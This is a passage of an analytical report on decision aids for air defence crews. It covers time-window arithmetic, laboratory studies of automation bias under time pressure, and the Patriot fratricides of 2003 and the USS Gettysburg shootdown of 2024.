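The comparison put the people at a disadvantage in other ways too. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the organisers had deliberately given crews problems outside their normal training. Crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people tended to forget it under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could process. Ohlund said that none of the tools was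 ready for operational use, and that producing options is one of 13 steps towards a plan.

A published time of 8 seconds also excludes the time an officer needs to review the options. In DASH 2, two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes, so a person or other software must shorten the list before a crew with a minute to spare can use it. None of these tasks was air defence, where people working without an aid take seconds rather than a quarter of an hour, so a saving of 15 minutes in Las Vegas does not show how much time an aid would save at a Patriot console.

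### What crews have now

Aegis and Patriot crews have used decision aids for decades, but these mostly follow rules written by people, so experience with them only partly applies to aids that learn.

The Army's newer command system for Patriot is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman and approved by the Pentagon for full-rate production in 2023. It connects different radars and launchers in one network, so a battery can fire on a track from a radar elsewhere. IBCS probably helps within the decision window mainly by providing earlier and better tracks, since a radar closer to the attacker can detect a low-flying missile before the battery's own radar can.

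Golden Dome was still under development in May 2026, so statements about its software describe how it is meant to help operators. The evidence for decision aids in late 2026 consists of the long records of old systems, trials of newer tools on simplified or different tasks, and many promises.

### When a crew needs an aid

The usual argument for aids is that threats now arrive faster than people can think. Jones and colleagues put it bluntly: in the most demanding case, the defence "must take full advantage of automation, regardless of risk factors". Whether that follows depends on a comparison between the time the crew needs and the time it has. If n tracks appear together, each needs s seconds of judgement, and k operators share them evenly, the crew copes roughly when:

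n × s / k ≤ T

where T is the decision window. No single judgement can take longer than T either.

An aid reduces s. But a defender can also raise T, raise k or reduce n. For ten tracks at 15 seconds each and the 69-second window of the subsonic sea-skimmer, one operator would need 150 seconds, and quite different measures solve the problem:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| An aid cuts each judgement to 6 s | One operator finishes in 60 s |
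| Three operators share the tracks | The busiest finishes in 60 s |
| Better IFF or closed airspace removes six tracks | One operator finishes in 60 s |
| Earlier detection adds 81 s | One operator finishes just in time |

So if a raid overwhelms one unaided operator, something has to change, but the raid alone does not prove that the crew needs an aid.

The case for a decision aid is stronger when the window is very short. Against the supersonic sea-skimmer the crew has 7 seconds, but a single judgement takes 15, so extra operators don't help. Earlier warning would help if it gave the crew 8 more seconds, in which the missile flies about 8 kilometres. Mounting the radar 42 metres above the water instead of 20 would give the crew those seconds. But a heavy radar that high can make a ship unstable, an aircraft carrying the radar has to be in the air when the attack comes, and neither option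 helps a crew already under attack with the equipment it has.

Rules can use up time as well. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes rules of engagement that required a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft could often fire on the ship before leaving that airspace. Suppose it flies at 250 metres per second, can fire from 50 kilometres away and leaves its airspace 30 kilometres from the ship. It is then in firing range for 80 seconds before the crew may warn it. A rule that allowed a warning at 100 kilometres would give the crew 200 seconds before the aircraft came into range. No software could recover that time while the old rule stood. The rule had a purpose, though, because a warning to a pilot over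 his own country can look like a provocation.

Training is another way to reduce s. According to Johnston and colleagues, earlier TADMUS experiments found that training and the aid each improved performance under stress. All the programme's training methods together would take about twelve and a half hours. The researchers planned a final experiment in which one group of teams would get both the aid and a shorter course, and the other group would get neither. This could show whether the package worked, but not how much of the gain came from the aid. Five earlier teams had used the aid alone, too few for a firm comparison.

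Supporters of aids are right that each alternative has limits, and that relying on any one alone could leave a defender without it during a raid. Closing the airspace keeps airliners out, but the defender's own jets are still flying. IFF helps only while transponders work. With 40 friendly aircraft in range and a 5 per cent failure rate, the crew has on average two silent friends to identify by other means. Extra operators need coordinating, and they do not shorten the queue for the one officer who may approve a shot. Earlier warning can be lost if the attacker destroys the radar that provides it.

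Rules set in advance, such as an order to fire at anything supersonic that comes in low from a given direction, are often proposed as an alternative to software. They let people make the judgement when they have time to think. But somebody still has to recognise within 7 seconds that a track meets the conditions. If software does that, the crew has a decision aid, or full automation if the software also fires. With such a rule, the aid doesn't need to be elaborate. A few lines of logic may be enough for a case that leaves little doubt, and they are easier to test than a trained model.

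An aid is therefore hard to avoid when the time available is shorter than one unaided judgement takes and there is no earlier warning, or when more tracks arrive at once than the whole crew can handle. These conditions occur, but they cover fewer situations than the claim that modern missiles have made human judgement too slow. The case for machine learning is narrower still, because filtering, ranking and assignment all work without it, and the TADMUS teams improved with a display that mostly rearranged information their ship already had.

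Even where an aid is necessary, it may save less time than its speed suggests, because checking its output also takes time. Suppose it labels a track hostile at once and the officer has 7 seconds to decide. Checking five cues at 3 seconds each would take 15 seconds, so the officer can decide in time only by checking two cues at most or accepting the label unchecked.

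## Why less time leads people to rely more on advice

Whether an officer should accept a label unchecked depends on how accurate the officer could be alone in the time left, compared with the decision aid. With 7 seconds left, accepting a "hostile" label may be the best decision available, but it is automation bias if a glance at the altitude would have shown that the label was wrong.

### When following the aid makes sense

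Suppose that a person who looks at a track for t seconds without an aid judges it correctly with probability:

p(t) = 1 − 0.5 × e^(−t/10)

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that at t = 0 the person guesses between "hostile" and "harmless" and is right half the time. Each further 10 seconds removes about 63 per cent of the remaining errors. The aid answers at once and is right 90 per cent of the time.

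| Time to look | Person alone is right | Aid is right | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 90% | Aid |
| 7 s | 75% | 90% | Aid |
| 16 s | 90% | 90% | Equal |
| 30 s | 97.5% | 90% | Person |
| 69 s | over 99.9% | 90% | Person |

The person and the aid are equally accurate when 0.5 × e^(−t/10) = 0.1, which gives t = 10 × ln 5, or about 16 seconds. With only 7 seconds to judge the supersonic sea-skimmer, a person who ignores the aid is 15 percentage points less accurate than one who follows it. Following the aid is worse when there are 69 seconds, as with the subsonic missile, because it leads to 10 errors in 100 tracks instead of about 1 in 2,000. But if ten subsonic missiles arrive together, a single operator has only about 7 seconds for each, so following the aid is again more accurate.

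The crossover point depends on how accurate the aid is. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, the person needs about 39 seconds to match it. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, the person becomes more accurate than the aid after 5 seconds and should ignore it even in a 7-second window. Relying more on an aid as time runs out is therefore reasonable in itself, provided the aid is accurate enough.

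### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the officer and the aid make errors independently. If they do, an officer who is right 75 per cent of the time and an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree on a wrong answer in only 2.5 cases out of 100, and when they agree, they will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But both may be relying on the same evidence, such as a silent transponder. In the extreme case, where the officer is wrong whenever the aid is, they will agree on a wrong answer in 10 cases out of 100. When they agree, they will be right only 88 per cent of the time, though the officer would find the agreement just as reassuring.

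The model also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. Suppose that destroying an airliner is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, and that a "hostile" label is right 90 per cent of the time. Firing on the label then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and holding fire has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The officer should hold fire, even though the label is probably right and the officer's own judgement is less reliable.

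An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time on average can also be much less accurate on difficult tracks. Suppose it is right on 99 per cent of routine tracks, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 54 per cent of difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. An officer who averages 75 per cent in 7 seconds might manage 65 per cent on the difficult tracks, and would do better to overrule the aid on those. But the officer would first have to recognise which tracks are difficult, and that also takes time.

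Finally, the formula assumes that a crew with enough time can identify any track, but some tracks stay ambiguous however long the crew watches them. If a person's accuracy on such tracks levelled off at 85 per cent, it would never match that of an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time on them.

### Agreement, wrong advice and trust

Time pressure might make people agree with an aid more often overall, agree with it more often when it is wrong, or say they trust it more. Evidence that time pressure has one of these effects does not show that it has the others.

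More agreement can be good, since most advice from a decent aid is right. Even a rise in agreement with wrong advice is hard to interpret, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and some of these will match the aid's. When the aid is wrong, a person in the model who never looks at it still gives the same wrong answer 2.5 per cent of the time with 30 seconds per track, and 25 per cent of the time with 7 seconds. A researcher who counted only matching answers would wrongly report this as a tenfold rise in over-reliance.

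To avoid this, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered alone. Reliance is useful when the aid is right and the person would have been wrong, and harmful when the aid is wrong and the person would have been right. In the other cases of a two-way choice, following the aid changes nothing. If errors are independent, the model gives these results for 100 tracks on which the person always follows the aid:

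| Time to look | Errors avoided by following the aid | Errors caused by following the aid | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15 fewer errors |
| 30 s | 2.25 | 9.75 | 7.5 more errors |

*Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how the importance of a decision affects reliance, measured reliance on correct advice separately from reliance on wrong advice. Participants who thought for longer rejected more of both. If a deadline has the opposite effect, it should lead people to accept more of both. The experiment does not prove this, because participants chose how long to think and may have taken longer over harder cases.

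Stated trust differs from reliance, since people can follow advice that they doubt. The experimental findings described below show what people did, and none of them shows that a deadline makes people trust an aid more.

### When a deadline increases dependence

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment closest to the model. Participants used an automated aid to detect targets in a simulated drone task, and the researchers varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations were more likely to depend on them. As the model predicts, this improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when reliability was low.

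Rice and colleagues thought time pressure might reduce under-reliance on good aids. Rice and Keller had earlier found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did as well or better. The follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), varied how hard the targets were to find. The benefit of time pressure was smaller for easy targets, presumably because a person who can spot a target at once gains little from relying more on an aid.

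Rieger and Manzey (2020) did not find even that limited benefit. Their participants screened X-ray images of luggage for 9 or 4.5 seconds, working alone, with a highly reliable aid or with an unreliable one. People working alone did worse under the shorter limit. People with an aid also did worse when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came afterwards. The shorter limit never improved overall performance, and in most cases person and aid together did worse than the aid alone.

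*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, by Rieger and Manzey, reports two later experiments in which participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. The researchers used mouse movements to measure how much of the image they searched. People searched less under time pressure, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. The aid made up for the accuracy lost to the deadline, but people using it were still less accurate than the aid alone, whether time pressure was high or low. They were therefore checking too little to catch the aid's mistakes, while still overruling it often enough to add some of their own.

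The effect also appears in tasks other than searching pictures. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject an aid's advice on assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. With 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display did not remove the effect of time pressure. Less accurate use could mean accepting more bad advice, rejecting more good advice, or both.

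### Asking for help with a missile plan

In all these experiments, participants received advice without asking for it. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether hurried people would seek it out. Participants matched Tomahawk cruise missiles with missions, either by hand or by calling on software that proposed a complete plan. The plan always met the fixed constraints, such as the type of warhead, but it was usually not the best possible. The task resembles weapon assignment in air defence, though participants had minutes instead of seconds.

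Each participant did two scenarios with a five-minute limit. In one, new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again. The odds of making more calls to the software were about twice as high in that scenario. With only 16 people in the analysis, mostly students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.42, so the true effect could be small or very large. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios, and neither did the sequences of actions participants used to solve the problem.

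The new orders also created more work by spoiling part of the existing plan, so some of the extra calls may reflect the need to start again rather than the shortage of time. A call for help also does not amount to full reliance, because the participant could still alter the plan.

Interviews afterwards showed that people had responded differently. Several told Boussemart and colleagues that they should have used the software after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect. The best performer under pressure accepted the software's plan as good enough, which left time to improve it by changing the assignment of two missiles.

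### What happens when the advice is wrong

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues at Harvard (2024) studied bad advice directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave online participants logic puzzles about choosing medicine for sick aliens. The aid recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Participants under time pressure saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, but they could go over it.

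In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, they agreed with wrong or inferior advice 51 per cent of the time without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

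The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 new participants only one condition:

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an aid | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Time per puzzle with advice shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Agreement with wrong or inferior advice | 41% | 59% |

Under time pressure, agreement with bad advice rose by 18 percentage points, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But the aid also improved accuracy more when people were hurrying (by 23 points) than when they were not (by 11), because their accuracy without it fell so much. Some of the extra agreement may be coincidence, since hurried people are more likely to choose an inferior medicine on their own. These results are the best evidence here that a deadline increases agreement with bad advice, but they do not show that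 people would have been better off without the aid.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. Those who agreed with bad advice in the first part of the session tended to do so again in the second. The half of participants who agreed with bad advice least often scored better with the aid than either unaided people or the aid alone, even under time pressure. When hurried, the other half scored better than unaided people but not better than the aid alone.

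Less time changed experts' reliance on advice in a different way. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from real image-recognition software. For half the images, they had a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

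In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without help followed wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make this kind of automation bias more frequent. In many of the 560 judgements this error was impossible, because the software was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among the remaining judgements must be higher than 7 per cent. The advice also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements.

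The average error in the final answer was larger with a countdown, at 28 percentage points across 19 cases, compared with 19 points across the 19 cases without one. This comparison is fragile because it depends on so few cases and the researchers did not test it for significance.

Their evidence that experts leaned more on the advice in general is better. They measured reliance as:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

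An expert who first says 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 scores 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the formula does not account for direction, so an expert who moved from 40 to 30, away from the advice, would still score 0.25. After two weeks, an expert might also change an estimate for reasons unrelated to the advice, and the formula would count this as reliance. Having a group judge the images twice without any aid would have shown how much of the score comes from such changes.

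*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that separately estimated how much weight experts gave to the advice and to their own first judgement. They gave the advice nearly as much weight as their own estimate. Time pressure increased the weight of the advice, but their own estimate still counted slightly more. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided judgements, relied on the software less. The reanalysis refines the earlier finding but is not an independent replication, because it used the same participants and images.

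A 10-second limit did not reduce these experts' accuracy much overall. Their average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points with the software, and from 13.6 to 15.3 when they worked alone.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the largest recent test of a reliable aid. In the experiment, 129 online participants saw each pair of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They decided whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

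The system improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces only briefly, so relying on it was useful then. Its wrong verdicts made people less accurate at all three viewing durations. The researchers expected participants to accept more wrong verdicts after the shortest look, but found no significant increase. Each participant received only two wrong verdicts at each duration, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate increase.

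### Cadets and officers as drone operators

Fewer of these studies use military participants, and their results suggest the opposite. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios had a clear answer, while others involved weighing a military gain against the risk of harming civilians.

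Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that clearly did not and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. The researchers reported no effect of time pressure or of the AI system on these rates. Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI system and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings averaged 69 with the AI system and 75 without it, and 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15.

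Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure are consistent with pressure increasing over-reliance. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed any advice. The attack rate is also a poor measure of reliance, because an aid might wrongly recommend an attack in some scenarios and wrongly advise against one in others. People could then follow it every time without changing their overall attack rate much.

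*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about another experiment with cadets and officers as drone operators, addresses this problem by including obviously wrong recommendations. Participants with the AI system were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but greater time pressure did not increase this tendency. This is direct evidence, from people with military training, against the simplest version of the claim that time pressure causes over-reliance. The finding may not extend to subtle errors, because a person can reject an obviously bad recommendation in a few seconds but may need longer to question a plausible one, such as a "hostile" label on an airliner with a dead transponder.

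### Busy operators without a deadline

An operator can be short of attention even without time pressure. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that competing tasks use up the mental resources a person needs to decide when to rely on an aid, so the decision becomes more intuitive.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a study of people in this position. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule while also doing other jobs, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, and no fixed deadline prevented them from doing so.

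In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, 21 to 75 per cent of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. So people skip checks even when they have time for them, and a longer decision window would not eliminate automation bias.

Manzey and colleagues found two other causes of the same mistake. Some people saw the contradictory reading and discounted it in favour of the aid. Others opened the right reading but did not take in what it showed, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. A short deadline would make incomplete checking more likely because each check takes time. Its effect on the other two causes is less clear, and a log of button presses could not detect them because the operator opens the right reading in both cases.

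The type of error that an aid makes also affects what busy people do. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones under a high workload. An aid that monitored the drone's instruments was perfect for one group and 60 per cent reliable for two others, mostly raising false alarms for one and mostly missing faults for the other. The results fitted a theory in which false alarms make people slower to act on an alert, while misses make them watch the instruments more closely when there is no alert. An air defence crew could therefore follow "hostile" labels too readily and still be suspicious of a quiet screen, or doubt the labels and trust a quiet screen too much. But all the groups had a high workload, so the experiment cannot show what effect the workload had.

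### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement may depend on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own opinion. Swaroop and colleagues describe advice as an anchor. People start from it and adjust as they think, and they stop adjusting sooner when time is short. But if they have already formed an opinion, that opinion is the anchor, and a short deadline should make them less likely to change it in response to advice.

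In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants estimated quantities and solved spatial problems, giving their own answer before seeing a suggestion from an AI system. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to weigh it. The effect of shortening their first look at the problem varied by task.

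| Experiment | First to appear | Where the time was short | Reliance when time was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Advice | The whole puzzle | Higher |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Person's answer | The whole puzzle | Slightly higher |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Advice, two weeks after the person's own estimate | The whole judgement | Higher |
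| Hua and colleagues | Person's answer | Looking at the faces | Higher |
| Cao and colleagues | Person's answer | Weighing the advice | Lower |

People may lean on advice more when a deadline weakens their own judgement, and less when it leaves no time to change their minds. This explanation fits the findings fairly well, but it was made after the fact, and the tasks studied differ in many other ways. If it is right, air defence crews who are short of time risk relying more on software whenever it labels a track before an officer has looked at it, as happens in Patriot's automatic identification mode.

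How long advice takes to use also matters. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions alone and then again with a literature search system. Their share of correct answers rose from 36 to 65 per cent under little time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 per cent under high time pressure. A search system doesn't supply an answer to copy, so people in a hurry got less out of it. An aid that shows an officer the evidence for a label could also help less when time is short, even if it is safer than a bare label when there is time to read it.

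Higher stakes have inconsistent effects on how much people rely on advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people assigning unmanned vehicles checked the aid more and rejected more of its wrong advice when a decision carried a higher financial risk. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more, though the difference was not significant. People in the first experiment could use a calculator to check the advice, for a small penalty. Higher stakes may encourage checking only where it is possible, and 7 seconds may not be enough time.

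Some of the disagreement comes from later papers that describe the same experiment differently. Salatino and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage study as a case of people agreeing with many incorrect recommendations under time pressure, whereas Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on automation when time is critical. Rieger and Manzey's own conclusions are about accuracy, which either behaviour can reduce.

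### How little of this involves air defence crews

None of these experiments tested air defence crews. The participants were students, online workers, medical staff, cadets and officers playing drone operators. Two other studies did test air defence personnel, but neither compared different amounts of time. In the TADMUS trial, researchers compared Navy teams with and without a decision aid in a realistic air defence scenario. At Fort Bliss, Patriot officers received the same information in different orders.

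Trained crews might rely on advice less than these participants did. They can judge a routine track faster, so their accuracy would overtake the aid's sooner, and the more experienced pathology staff did rely less on the software. But crews also face much shorter time limits than most of the participants. Of the experiments with a stated limit, only those on luggage, faces and drone attacks allowed less than the 7 seconds in the supersonic example. Luggage screeners also had everything they needed in one image, whereas an officer has to gather several cues from different places, and some may not have arrived.

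Good evidence is also scarce for a practical reason. Researchers can measure harmful reliance only when the aid is wrong, which rarely happens with a reliable aid. Suppose that operators accept 40 per cent of wrong labels when they have time and 50 per cent when they do not. By a standard calculation that treats every judgement as independent, researchers would need about 385 wrong labels under each time limit for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, that means about 3,850 tracks per time limit, or more than 190 for each of 20 operators. Hua and colleagues, with 129 participants, had 258 wrong verdicts at each duration. Researchers could save time by planting more errors, but that would make the aid worse, and operators might sensibly stop following it.

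## How trust and mistrust have failed in real engagements

Accident inquiries cover trained crews working at their own consoles in a war, whom the laboratory studies of reliance left out. In each of the four main cases here, a crew fired on an aircraft that was no threat, and in three of the cases people died. Too much trust in a machine does not explain all four, because aboard one ship the computer had the right data but the crew believed something else.

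### Patriot, 2003: a wrong label accepted

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two destroyed these aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent that alarmed the Army.

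That rate is per engagement. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties in the first 30 days, when 41,000 were flown, but many of those flights never came near a battery. Neither figure gives the software's error rate on aircraft, because the software could also have mislabelled aircraft that crews then chose not to fire on.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The Patriot crew therefore thought it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no reply, probably because the jet's IFF equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some communications equipment that would have shown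 the crew more of the surrounding air traffic. The crew fired in self-defence.

The British inquiry listed several causes, including the software's broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. It judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, and narrower criteria might have too. Less trust in the software would have helped if it had made the crew wait, but they could have been killed if the label had been correct.

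After the Tornado was shot down, commanders trusted the system less and had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this precaution failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion level, wanted to be prepared and told them to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed the F/A-18.

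The tactical director had not meant to order a shot. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot in the rush. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the 2003 errors to people who confirmed a wrong label in semi-automatic mode, but in this case nobody knowingly approved a launch.

Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 also differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that interference had caused a false track. Under either account, the commanders were already suspicious of the software, and more suspicion would not have prevented the accident. A display that showed the tactical director what "ready" would set off might have prevented it. More time would have helped only if he had used it to ask which mode the batteries were in.

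### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how such accidents had become possible in the air defence branch. He worried about operators who did not take in what their displays showed and who had what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

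They traced the problem to the design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had properly worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".

Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and written procedures did not include warnings about it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. An operator might still check a label for other reasons, but would not know that this mistake was likely.

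Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made matters worse. The Army was very pleased with the system. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but none were lost. The culture that followed emphasised, in a phrase Hawley quotes, "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

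Patriot training at the time rewarded speed at fixed drills, and units put inexperienced people in key posts. A crew could pass every evaluation without ever having seen a confusing radar track. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley calls the result automation bias, but the crew was also partly misinformed, because nobody had told them about a known fault. He warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them to do.

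His diagnosis deserves some caution. He had argued against relying on the automatic mode since 1992 and wrote that the accidents did not surprise him, so the case confirmed what he already believed. He also worked out the causal chain after the accidents. The same software, culture and training were present in the nine successful engagements, and two accidents are too few to establish which factor mattered most.

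The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, separately reached a similar view. Its unclassified summary describes largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software. But it gives equal prominence to poor IFF performance and to batteries that had too little information about the wider air picture. Even a sceptical crew would have lacked that information.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: silence from faulty equipment

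The cruiser USS Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts when it fired two missiles at American jets over the Red Sea. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The next table follows the account in Air Force Times, with one detail from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Times are in UTC on 21 December, and the last three entries fall on 22 December local time.

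| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | American forces launch strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, is down |
| Until shortly before the shots | Gettysburg reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at two F/A-18s; the first missile hits, the second misses |
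| From 23:25 | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us"; the battle watch captain orders no cease-fire for almost five minutes |

The two people in the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the second jet considered ejecting, but the pilot switched on the afterburners and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Business Insider.

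Gettysburg's crew mistook the two jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had answered the American strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, so the crew had reason to look for an attack. People on the ship also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The system correctly tagged the jets "unknown", but the crew took the missing "friendly" label as evidence that they were not friendly, as though IFF and the data link were working.

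CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank, writes that Gettysburg deployed with known faults in three systems: IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that lets ships combine their radar data. Some IFF replies appeared late, and some did not match the tracks from the shared network. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed and the new operators had not heard about the IFF problem.

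A calculation with invented figures shows why that mattered. Suppose a crew puts the odds that a track is a missile at 1 to 10 before checking IFF. No missile answers the challenge, and with working equipment only 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer. Silence then multiplies the odds by 20, raising the chance of a missile to 67 per cent. If faults leave half of all friendly aircraft without a visible reply, silence multiplies the odds by only 2, and the chance is 17 per cent. The crew made this kind of mistake by treating silence as if the ship's IFF were working.

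Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, among other failings. They laid most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month later.

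The official explanations differ in how much weight they give the equipment. The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. It does not mention IFF or the data link. Yet TWZ reported one Navy officer as saying that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another as saying that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis. Training was also a real problem, as Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

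Better equipment would probably have prevented the shots, since working IFF should have shown the jets as friendly. A plain warning that IFF was faulty would have been easier to provide and might have been enough. Less trust in the IFF display would also have helped, because a captain who doubted it could have asked the carrier by radio which aircraft were still in the air. Doubting the whole system in the middle of a missile attack, however, could have let a real missile through.

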